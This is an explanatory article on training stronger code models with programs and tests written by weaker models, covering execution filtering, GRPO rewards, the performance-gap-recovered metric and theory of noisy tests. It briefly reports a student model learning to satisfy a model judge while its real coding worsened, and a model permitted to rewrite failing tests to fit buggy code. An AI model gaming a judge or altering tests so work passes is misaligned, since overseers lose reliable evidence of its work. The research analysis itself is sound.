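# Training stronger code models on programs and tests written by weaker models

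## How a weaker model can train a stronger one to write code

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Its developers usually improve it with material from people or a more capable model, such as worked solutions or tests that a program has to pass. When a weaker model trains a stronger one instead, the weaker model (the weak supervisor) writes the programs or tests, and the stronger model (the strong student) learns from them. Programming is an unusual subject for such training because a computer can run whatever either model writes. Part of the supervision therefore comes from running the code rather than from the weak model's judgment, and the main dispute is over how much that part helps.

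### Why anyone trains on a weaker model's output

People steer today's models largely by judging their output, which works only while the judges can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or for fidelity to the user's intentions. Its experiments use a small model in place of the human supervisor. This lets experimenters measure how well the stronger model learns, because they can withhold the right answers during training and use them afterwards to grade it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, also cites the limits of human supervision as a reason for working on the problem. A small model's mistakes may not resemble a human reviewer's, so success with a weak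 model is only indirect evidence about human supervisors.

Weaker models also tend to need less computation. The computation needed to write each token (a word or piece of one) grows in proportion to the number of the model's parameters, the values that training adjusts. On a fixed computing budget, a model a third the size can therefore write about three times as many solutions. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared two Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, on mathematics problems under equal computing budgets. At the lower of two budgets, the smaller model's larger set of samples had 11% higher coverage, meaning the share of problems with at least one right answer. Human raters also found that its solutions reached the right answer by wrong reasoning at a 7% higher rate. Fine-tuning on the smaller model's samples still produced better models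 than fine-tuning on the larger model's, even when the model being trained was Gemma2-27B itself.

But Bansal and colleagues had an answer key, and they discarded every solution whose final answer didn't match it. Someone who wants to train a stronger model on a weaker model's code needs another way to check that code, usually tests.

### Programs to imitate, tests to filter, tests to reward

The weak supervisor's work can reach the student through three channels, and many experiments mix them.

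In the simplest method, the weak supervisor writes programs and the student learns to imitate them through fine-tuning. The student is a model that has already learned from a large body of text. A trainer shows it tasks paired with the supervisor's programs and adjusts its parameters so that it assigns those programs a higher probability. Formally, fine-tuning maximises the average of log p(program | task) over the examples. This objective does not depend on whether the programs work, so a bug that recurs in the examples becomes more probable along with the correct code around it.

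The content of the examples therefore matters a good deal. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model called Codex on public code and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each, a measure called pass@1. Further fine-tuning on standalone, correctly implemented functions raised this to 37.7%. Correctness may not explain the whole gain, because standalone functions also resemble the test problems more than ordinary code files do.

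In the filtering channel, the weak supervisor writes several programs for each task, a computer runs them against tests, and the trainer fine-tunes the student only on the programs that pass. This is called execution filtering. It can remove bad programs but can't supply good ones, so if the weak supervisor never solves a task and the tests are good, that task drops out of the training data. The results also depend heavily on who wrote the tests. Trusted tests come with the task, usually from people, and researchers treat them as the ground truth. If the weak supervisor writes the tests too, they are no longer an independent check on its programs.

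When tests serve as a reward, the student learns by reinforcement learning. It writes programs, the tests score them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The scoring can be very simple. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a function of a few lines that runs a program against a file of tests and returns 1 if they all pass, or 0 if any fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. In practice, trainers also isolate the run from the rest of the machine, since generated code can do damage. The student doesn't need to see any programs by the weak supervisor, so it can find solutions that the supervisor could not have written. But everything it learns from this training about good and bad programs comes through the tests.

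A weak model may be able to write useful tests because a test does not require a complete solution, as *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, someone testing a route-finding program can draw a map of three towns, find the shortest route by eye, and use it as the expected answer, without needing an algorithm that handles a whole country. But tests this easy to write can miss errors, and the paper gives an example of a correct but naive test that careless programs pass.

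### How GRPO turns test results into training

Many of the reinforcement learning experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each task the student writes a group of attempts, commonly 8 or 16, and the tests give each attempt a reward. GRPO then works out an advantage for each attempt i:

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

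Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each passing attempt and −0.58 for each failing one.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations avoid dividing by it by setting the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) shows in a short lemma that the rewards then contribute nothing to the update, because the student has no better attempt to move towards and no worse one to move away from. The update can still include a separate penalty, which some trainers add to keep the student close to a reference model, but this penalty provides no information about the task.

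Silent groups, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, are common. If a student solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate and eight attempts, about two groups in three are silent. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the silent share at 44% for groups of eight across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. The paper also proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation of a group's rewards sets the strength of the update, which is greatest when the group splits evenly between passes and failures.

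GRPO compares the rewards of different attempts and does not separately check whether the programs are correct, so tests that favour wrong programs will push the student towards writing them.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare experiments with different models, researchers often report the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues define as

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

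The ceiling is the score that the same strong model reaches when it trains with trusted supervision. If the weak supervisor solves 40% of a set of problems, the student solves 55% after training on the supervisor's output, and the ceiling is 60%, then the student has gained 15 of the 20 possible points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student matches its supervisor, and 1 means the weak supervision worked as well as the trusted kind. Values below 0 and above 1 are possible. On a dataset of chat preferences, Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.23 for the best method that two researchers tuned by hand and 0.97 for one that AI agents found.

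The formula can mislead because it measures gains from the supervisor's score, not from the student's own starting point. If the strong model in the example already solved 52% before any weak supervision, then 12 of its 15 points did not come from the training, yet the PGR is still 0.75. The formula is also unstable when the gap is narrow. With a supervisor at 58% and a ceiling at 60%, a chance change of one percentage point in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5. The raw scores are therefore worth checking whenever a study gives them.

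### What a passing test proves

Running a program shows what it outputs on a given input, regardless of what the weak supervisor believes. A unit test is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. Running the code can't determine what that expected output should be, so it has to come from another source, which software engineers call the test oracle. Language models are fallible oracles. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), test suites from all three models studied produced assertion errors when run against HumanEval's own solutions, and many of the tests specified the wrong expected output.

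The other gap is inputs that no test covers. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, but most of its functions accept an unlimited number of inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on nearly all other inputs.

A small task shows both gaps. The instruction is "return the second largest distinct value in a list", and the weak supervisor writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second item from the end. For [1,2,3] this gives 2, as it should. For [3,3,2] the sorted list is [2,3,3] and the program returns 3, although the second largest distinct value is 2. A correct program, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, removes the duplicates first. (It assumes that the list has at least two distinct values.) Here is how the two programs fare on some possible tests, with f standing for whichever program is under test:

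| Test | Buggy program: `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Correct program: `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` |
|---|---|---|
| `f([1,2,3]) == 2` | passes | passes |
| `f([1,2,2,3]) == 2` | passes | passes |
| `f([3,3,2]) == 3` | passes | fails |
| `f([3,3,2]) == 2` | fails | passes |

A wrong program that passes the tests is a false positive, and a correct program that fails them is a false negative. The tests on [1,2,3] and [1,2,2,3] are both correct, but the buggy program passes them because the bug appears only when the largest value repeats. Whoever wrote the second test evidently thought of duplicates, but didn't repeat the largest value. The test that expects 3 from [3,3,2] is worse because the buggy program passes it and a correct program fails it. Whoever wrote that test overlooked the word "distinct", as did whoever wrote the buggy program. If one weak model wrote both, the program will pass the test because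 both contain the same misunderstanding.

The damage depends on how the weaker model's programs and tests are used. Under plain imitation, the student copies `sorted(xs)[-2]` with the rest of the program. Execution filtering with only the easy test keeps both buggy and correct programs, while filtering with the mistaken test keeps the buggy ones and removes the correct ones. Now suppose the tests supply the reward for a GRPO group of eight attempts, six correct and two with the bug. With only the easy test, all eight pass, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the group. If the mistaken test is added, only the two buggy attempts pass both tests. Each of them gets an advantage of +1.73 and each correct attempt gets −0.58, which pushes a mostly correct student towards the bug. If the test had expected 2 instead of 3, each correct attempt would have got +0.58 and each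 buggy one −1.73.

False negatives can occur even without a misunderstanding of the task. The instruction doesn't say what should happen with [5,5], which has no second distinct value. A test that expects the program to return nothing would fail a program that stops with an error, though either behaviour is defensible. Trusted tests reject good programs too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of a widely used benchmark of software repairs. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject functionally correct solutions. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, so the rate for the whole set may well be lower. Still, a ceiling based on such tests is somewhat inaccurate, and so is any PGR calculated from it.

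### When the program and the test share a mistake

How often does a model write a test that endorses a bug? Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave eleven language models 318 Java methods with real bugs and asked for unit tests, then ran every test on the buggy method and on its repaired version. Of the tests that the models wrote while looking at buggy code, 3.84% passed the bug and failed the repair, like the test that expects 3 above. When the models looked at the repaired code instead, the figure was 0.46%. (Zhao and colleagues call such a test a false negative, since they count from the detection of a bug and not from the acceptance of a program.)

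Even a share under 4% can mislead a student, because most tests never touch the bug and only tests that separate the two versions can steer the student between them. From buggy code, each model wrote on average about 138 tests that favoured the bug and 104 that favoured the repair. The more capable test writers were not safer. Models that wrote a higher share of bug-finding tests from correct code also tended to write a higher share of bug-endorsing tests from buggy code (correlation 0.72).

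An obvious remedy is to have the weak supervisor write its tests without looking at any program. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) evaluated this with five models. It used faulty programs that the models had written for standard benchmarks, leaving out those that failed more than half of the reference tests, so the remaining faults were fairly subtle. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty program, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. Even in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see the faulty code, it may misread the task in the same way again.

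It matters whether a supervisor's errors are random or systematic. Random errors don't depend on what the program looks like, as when a tester makes a slip adding up a column of numbers. Systematic errors recur for programs of a certain kind, so a student can learn to trigger or avoid them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains mathematically why the supervisor's error rate alone is a poor guide. It studies students with a linear learning rule, which inherit the errors they can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the large part of the supervisors' error. Language models are not linear learners, so this is only an analogy for code, but a code model can certainly represent a systematic error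 such as "sort the list and take the second item from the end".

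## The view that running the code makes up for a weak supervisor

Optimists accept that weak models write bad tests, but argue that no single test has to be good. A computer can run every program against every test. Correct programs all give the same answers, while mistaken tests tend to be wrong in different ways, so with enough tests the mistakes should largely cancel. On this view, the weak supervisor only has to supply many quick guesses about what a program should output, and running the code against those guesses ranks the programs better than the supervisor could by reading them.

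The argument starts from the premise that a test is easier to write than a solution. Wang and colleagues measured both for two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on five sets of problems that run here roughly from easy to hard. The figures are percentages of correct tests and correct programs:

| Problem set | 7B model: tests | 7B model: programs | 14B model: tests | 14B model: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
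| MBPP (basic Python tasks) | 35.8 | 66.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| LiveBench | 26.5 | 31.1 | 27.8 | 36.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 26.9 | 35.7 | 33.5 |
| CodeContests | 26.7 | 21.2 | 43.8 | 25.6 |
| CodeForces | 18.9 | 5.4 | 20.7 | 7.3 |

So the premise that correct tests are easier to write than correct programs holds for hard problems and fails for easy ones. On CodeForces, a set of competition problems, both models wrote correct tests about three times as often as correct programs. On MBPP, the smaller model solved most of the tasks but got most of its tests wrong. (Formatting errors, which affected 9% of its tests, explain a few percentage points of this.) A supervisor most needs help on hard problems, so this pattern favors the view that running the code can make up for a weak supervisor. But most of the tests are wrong even there, so the view depends on whether pooling them can compensate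 for the errors.

### Choosing programs by agreement

An early demonstration, CodeT (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *CODET*, 2022), involved no training. One model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests for the same task. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then picks a program from the highest-scoring group.

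A small example from Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, shows why the number of programs matters. The task is to return the sum of two numbers, and a model has written four programs and five tests, of which the last two tests are wrong:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) | Tests passed | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
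| B (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| C (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| D (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Someone who only counted passes would choose program C. CodeT chooses A or B because two programs behaving identically is some evidence that both are correct. This assumes, as the CodeT paper states, that the model produces its programs and tests independently of each other and that two wrong programs seldom agree by chance.

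The gains were large for the time. With OpenAI's strongest Codex model, choosing among 100 programs this way raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%, without any trusted tests. On CodeContests, where correct programs were rare, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%, a much smaller gain in absolute terms.

Chen, Hong and colleagues then asked what the best possible choice would be when neither the programs nor the tests are reliable. Using Bayesian reasoning, they concluded that it is the most probable guess about which programs and tests are correct, given which programs passed which tests. Calculating this exactly would require knowing in advance how often programs and tests are correct and how often wrong programs pass tests. Their method, B4, replaces that knowledge with rough assumptions, the main one being that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. For five models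 on HumanEval, the rate at which they did so was close to zero on most problems. A wrong program has to make the matching mistake to pass a wrong test, and there are many ways to be wrong. This result is probably the best evidence for the optimistic view.

The same paper also proves when the simpler rules fail. Counting passes becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but for a fixed set of tests it fails as the number of wrong programs grows, because eventually one of them passes enough tests by chance to be chosen. CodeT improves with more programs if correct ones are common enough. If they are too rare, a group of wrong programs outscores them, and adding programs makes this error more likely. How unreliable tests are combined evidently matters in practice too. On HumanEval problems for which the model CodeGen had written both correct and wrong programs, choosing at random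 succeeded 32.5% of the time, counting passes 28.6%, CodeT 51.5%, and the best version of B4 58.0%.

### When more tests help

Wang and colleagues give a precise condition for pooling to work. Their theorem concerns one correct program and one wrong program, which a computer runs on the same m generated tests. The program that passes more tests ranks higher. The theorem uses these quantities:

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct, meaning that its expected output is the right one.
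- p_01 is the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test, because the test misses the bug.
- p_00 is the probability that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

The first digit in each subscript stands for the program and the second for the test, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The correct program needs no unknowns because the theorem assumes that it passes every correct test and fails every wrong one.

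Now score each test by what it does to the ranking. It counts +1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the wrong program passes, and 0 if the two programs get the same result. A +1 requires a correct test that catches the bug, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). A −1 requires a wrong test that the wrong program happens to satisfy, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. The average effect of a test is therefore

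μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

The correct program's lead after m tests is the sum of m such scores. If the tests are independent, the lead divided by m converges to μ as m grows, by the law of large numbers. So the probability that the correct program ranks higher approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative. If μ is zero, the probability approaches 1/2.

Suppose 60% of the tests are correct, and the wrong program passes half of the correct tests and a fifth of the wrong ones. Then μ = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. A single test puts the correct program ahead 30% of the time, puts the wrong one ahead 8% of the time and otherwise leaves them level. With 25 tests, the correct program leads about 96% of the time. A single test known to be correct would separate the two programs only half of the time, because even a correct test can miss the bug. In this example, 25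 tests from a supervisor that gets 40% of them wrong identify the correct program more often than one test that is certain to be right. This is about the strongest case for pooling tests.

Now suppose only 30% of the tests are correct, and the wrong program passes 60% of the correct tests and half of the incorrect ones. Then μ = 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.12 − 0.35 = −0.23. The wrong program leads 35% of the time after one test and about 95% of the time after 25, so adding more tests of the same kind when results are doubtful makes the ranking worse.

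The theorem also guarantees that, for positive μ, the correct program leads after m tests with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). This bound is very conservative. For μ = 0.22, about 500 tests are needed for the bound to reach 95%, but the actual probability reaches 95% after about 25.

Rearranging the condition gives the share of correct tests at which pooling begins to help:

p_u > p_00 / (1 − p_01 + p_00)

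In the first case this threshold is 29%, and in the second it is 56%. So most of the tests can be wrong, as long as wrong programs seldom pass them. For CodeGen on HumanEval, Chen, Hong and colleagues measured typical values of 0.3 for p_u, 0.4 for p_01 and 0.1 for p_00. These values give a threshold of only 14% and a μ of 0.11. Although μ is positive, counting passes did worse than chance for the same model. One reason is that the theorem compares a correct program with one wrong program, while the experiment made it compete with dozens at once. Another is that μ can be negative on some problems even when values averaged over many problems make it positive.

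### From ranking programs to training a student

A student in reinforcement learning doesn't need the single best program. It needs rewards that are higher for correct attempts on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what that requires under GRPO, the method that scores each attempt against the others in its group. They describe a faulty set of tests by two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that get the reward, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that get it. The difference between them is

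J = TPR − FPR

which statisticians know as Youden's index. Perfect tests have J = 1, and tests that reward correct and wrong attempts equally often have J = 0.

The quantity μ is the J of a single generated test. Under Wang and colleagues' assumptions, a correct program passes a randomly chosen generated test with probability p_u, and a wrong one passes it with probability p_u·p_01 + (1 − p_u)p_00. The first probability minus the second is μ. In the first worked case, the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.38, so μ is 0.22.

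With several tests, J also depends on how the trainer combines them. If an attempt must pass all five of a set of independent tests from the first case to earn the reward, correct attempts earn it 7.8% of the time and wrong ones 0.8%, so J falls to 0.07. If passing at least three is enough, the rates are 68% and 28%, and J rises to 0.40. Requiring an attempt to pass every test suits trusted tests, but it loses most of the benefit of pooling unreliable ones.

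If a student gets a task wrong with probability p, its average reward is q = TPR − J·p. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Under GRPO, a correct attempt has an expected advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and a wrong attempt has one of (FPR − q)/σ, a difference of J/σ.

For example, suppose the student is right half the time, and the tests reward 80% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones. Then J is 0.4, q is 0.6 and σ is about 0.49, so the expected advantage is +0.41 for a correct attempt and −0.41 for a wrong one. Perfect tests would give +1 and −1, so these tests still push training in the right direction, but less than half as strongly.

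For small training steps, Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for how the error probability changes, where η is the learning rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive (or zero, if p is exactly 0 or 1), so the sign of J sets the direction. Errors become rarer until they vanish if J is positive, and more common until they dominate if it is negative. At J = 0 the student only drifts. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow when the student nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

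The paper sums up the positive case as "rate, not fate." If J is above zero, noise changes how fast the student learns but not the level it finally reaches, so a trainer can make up for poor tests with more computation. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If this is right, a weak supervisor doesn't limit how good its student can become.

They tried it on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. The tests that came with the problems decided whether each attempt was correct, and the experimenters then flipped the verdicts at random to produce chosen rates of false positives and false negatives. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 training steps. The model began at about 12.8% of validation problems solved with one attempt, and finished as follows:

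| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The results clearly showed the change of direction at J = 0. A slightly negative J was enough to destroy nearly all of the model's ability. Part of that collapse may have another cause, because attempts that ran past the length limit received no reward, which would have made the true J even lower.

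The claim about fate, that noise doesn't change the final score as long as J is positive, is much less secure. Every noisy condition ended below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say that two passes through the data can't show where the curves would finally meet. Their analysis also gives an exception when the trainer adds a penalty for straying from a reference model. The student then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A smaller positive J weakens the push from the reward, so the student settles nearer to the reference model and noise does change the final score.

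The two conditions with J = 0.3 also deserve a closer look, because the same J gave different results. Wrongly rejecting 70% of correct programs did less harm than wrongly accepting 70% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues connect this with how quickly errors die out late in training, but that part of their theory favours tests without false negatives, which is the condition that did worse. The early phase explains it better. When 87% of attempts are wrong, σ is about 0.19 in the condition without false positives and 0.44 in the other, so J/σ is more than twice as large in the first. (The difference is smaller for the groups of eight in the experiment, since groups that seldom earn a reward are often silent.)

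Other experiments partly support the optimists. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one of the studies, a Qwen model learning mathematics rose from about 5% to 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But in the same study, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. J was 0.4 in that case, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow progress at worst. The choice of student evidently matters in a way that the equation leaves out.

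### What running the code adds

None of this evidence isolates the effect of running the code. An experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) comes close. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, using each problem's three trusted tests. In the ordinary condition, a computer ran the tests. In two others, a language model read the program and the tests and predicted which tests would pass, without running anything. The researchers then ran the students' programs on trusted tests for 90 other problems and averaged the share that passed. Before training, the student scored 0.487.

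The student's best score was 0.900 when a computer ran the tests, 0.871 with predictions from a model of 30 billion parameters, and 0.704 with predictions from a model of 4 billion. In that last run, the student's score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, so the student was learning to satisfy the judge at the expense of its programming. There was only one run per judge, but the drop from 0.900 to 0.704 is large and suggests that running the code helps most when the supervisor is weak.

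The tests in all three conditions were trusted, however, so the comparison leaves out wrong expected outputs, which running the code can't correct.

Optimists can also point to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on building its Llama 3 models. The smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, improved a good deal when they trained on code data from a larger, more capable model. The largest, with 405 billion, had no better model to learn from. In the first experiments, training it on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. Meta then added execution feedback, which the report describes as "a source of truth".

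For about a million programming dialogues, the model wrote a solution, software checked it for errors of form, and the model wrote unit tests to run on it. When a check failed, the model saw the error messages and tried again. Only dialogues that eventually passed every check went into the training data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after revision.

The report's discussion of the method doesn't quite establish that execution turns useless self-training into useful self-training, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It doesn't give the largest model's scores with and without the feedback, and the team made other changes, such as adding general rules of good programming to the instructions. The model also wrote the tests itself and was allowed to change a failing test to fit its program. Suppose it had written `sorted(xs)[-2]` for the second largest distinct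 value, along with the correct test that [3,3,2] should give 2. The test would fail, and if the model then changed the expected output to 3, the buggy program would enter the training data with a passing test. The supervisor and student are also the same model, so this isn't a case of a weaker model training a stronger one. The report does show that a leading developer found unchecked output inadequate and thought execution worth building into the process at scale.

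### Where the assumptions give way

The results on μ and J are sound mathematics, so the dispute is about whether their assumptions fit tests that a weak model writes.

The theorem on μ requires tests that fail independently. If the supervisor misreads the task once and writes 100 tests from that reading, they carry little more information than one test. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, p_00 is no longer small when programs and tests share a misunderstanding. A stronger student that understands the task better may avoid this problem, because its wrong programs need not resemble the supervisor's. This is the optimists' best reply, but no theorem can settle whether it holds, because that depends on the particular pair of models.

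In training, errors that affect a whole group of attempts can do less harm than independent ones. Plesner and colleagues compared ways of reversing 10% of test results. When they occasionally reversed every result in a group, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.891, close to the clean score. When they reversed individual results independently, it peaked at only 0.854, though from just two runs. The reason may be that reversing a whole group turns every advantage into its opposite. If this happens with probability r, the average push is 1 − 2r times the clean one, which is J again. Independent reversals instead scramble the order within a group.

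But these experimenters redrew the errors each time a task came up, so a task with reversed rewards in one round would probably have correct ones in the next, whereas a weak supervisor's mistaken test stays mistaken in every round. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object on similar grounds to the general idea that this kind of training tolerates noise. They call independent, identically distributed noise a strong assumption and argue that some earlier evidence of tolerance came from supposedly wrong labels that were partly right.

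Both the theorem and B4 also assume that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. This is nearly true by definition when each input has exactly one right output, but not when several outputs are acceptable. If a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to ten, some correct programs will pass a test that expects one particular pair, and others will fail it. Pooling then favours whichever answer the supervisor tends to give. This does little harm when the favoured programs are correct, but CodeT can do worse, because it puts correct programs that pass different tests into separate groups with lower scores.

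In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the student must also make some correct attempts at the start. If p is 1, the equation predicts no change, however good the tests are. Learning is also slow when correct attempts are rare. With perfect tests, the equation predicts that the student learns more than 100 times as fast on a task it solves half of the time as on one it solves 1% of the time. Tests can make rare successes more common, but they don't show the student a correct solution.

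The analysis also assumes that every wrong attempt has the same chance of a reward, so it leaves out systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi found that wrongly accepting a kind of program the student can learn to produce can stall or ruin training, even when such errors are rare at first.

J can easily turn negative, as in the task of finding the second largest distinct value. Suppose the student must pass both the easy test on [1,2,3] and the mistaken one that expects 3 from [3,3,2]. Programs that use `sorted(xs)[-2]` pass both, but no correct program does, so the true-positive rate is 0. If three quarters of the student's wrong attempts contain that bug, the false-positive rate is 0.75 and J is −0.75. By Rad and colleagues' equation, even a student that began by solving the task nine times out of ten would end up almost always failing it, and extra computation would only speed up the decline.

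Writing many more tests may not fix this. Suppose a tenth of the supervisor's tests repeat the largest value, and it overlooks the word "distinct" in 60% of those. Then 94% of all its tests are correct, but 90% can't tell the buggy program from a correct one. The remaining tests split into 4% that favour the correct program and 6% that favour the buggy one, so μ is −0.02 and a large enough pool ranks the buggy program first. Zhao and colleagues' counts from real Java bugs show a similar tendency when models write tests from buggy code. A supervisor can have a clearly positive J on average and still have a negative one on the tasks it misunderstands.

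## The view that the student is limited by its tests

Pessimists argue that a strong student with a weak supervisor ends up about as good as the supervisor's tests, however capable it was at the start. When the supervisor misinterprets a task, the student may interpret it better, but training still rewards the student for passing the supervisor's tests. If the tests accept a certain kind of wrong program, nothing in the training discourages the student from writing it. If they reject correct programs, the student learns not to write them. More samples and longer training don't help, because the same tests score every program.

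### A ceiling on the training data

When a model writes both the programs and the tests that filter them, the tests limit the quality of the training data. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, call this limit the verification ceiling. (It applies to the data and is not the ceiling in the formula for PGR.) In their notation, V(s; T) is the share of the tests T that a program s passes, and the training set for a problem p is

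{(p, s) : V(s; T) ≥ τ}

Developers usually set the threshold τ to 1, so that a program has to pass every test.

To measure the effect on a student, Gureja and colleagues fine-tuned Command 7B, a small model from the company Cohere, on 70,000 programs that had passed model-written tests. They mixed in as many public competition solutions and a little text that wasn't code. A more capable model, DeepSeek-v3, wrote the programs and the tests. It wrote the tests in three ways:

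- For a minimal suite, it saw only the problem.
- For a structured suite, it also saw a candidate program and the minimal tests, and aimed at edge cases and logic that those tests had missed.
- For a contrastive suite, it saw several candidate programs and wrote tests that at least one of them would fail.

With τ at 1, the student scored about 3 percentage points higher with structured test suites than with minimal ones, averaged over six benchmarks. With contrastive suites it scored another point higher, which was 7 points above the model before fine-tuning.

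Adding more tests of the same kind was less useful. A second test raised the student's score by 3 points, but going beyond two lowered it. Each extra test can reject a correct program, and stricter filtering disproportionately removed hard problems. Hard problems were valuable. In another comparison, a student trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained with those shares reversed, although the programs had to pass only 60% of their tests.

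Lowering the threshold τ from 1 to 0.7 raised scores on LBPP, a fairly difficult benchmark, by about a point with structured suites and somewhat less with contrastive ones, but reduced them by half a point with minimal suites. These differences are small for an average of three training runs, but there is good reason to expect the pattern.

For the earlier task of returning the second largest distinct value in a list, a minimal suite might have ten correct tests, only one of which repeats the largest value. The buggy program, `sorted(xs)[-2]`, passes nine, so a threshold of 1 rejects it and a threshold of 0.7 accepts it. A richer suite might repeat the largest value in five of its ten tests but give the wrong expected output in one of those five. The correct program then passes nine tests, and the buggy one passes six: the five ordinary tests and the mistaken one. A threshold of 1 rejects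 both programs, while 0.7 accepts only the correct one. A single failure is often caused by a wrong test when the suite is thorough, but it may be the only sign of a bug when the suite is minimal.

Human programmers then reviewed the model's tests for 300 of the Python programs. These were minimal suites, the weakest of the three kinds. The reviewers judged 21% of the tests correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the programs that the model's tests had rejected, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.07 between the verdicts of the model's tests and those of the experts' tests, compared with 0.77 between junior and senior experts.

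The tests were poor but did only modest damage, which counts against the view that a student can be no better than its tests. For each of 41,000 problems, Gureja and colleagues collected one program that passed the tests and one that failed. The passing programs satisfied 85% of their tests on average and the failing ones 5%, but a student trained on the passing programs scored only 3 points higher than one trained on the failing programs. Some of the failing programs were probably correct. Even so, much of what the student learned evidently didn't depend on the tests' verdicts. These results show that better tests help and that strict use of bad ones discards good programs, but "ceiling" is a strong word for that. The supervisor was also the more capable model, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens with a weak one.

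### Why a weak author's filtered programs hide more bugs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) provide earlier evidence about weak models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied what happens when a model is asked for programs until one passes the tests, which is also how execution filtering gathers its data. They used tests from HumanEval and MBPP, then ran the passing programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same problems.

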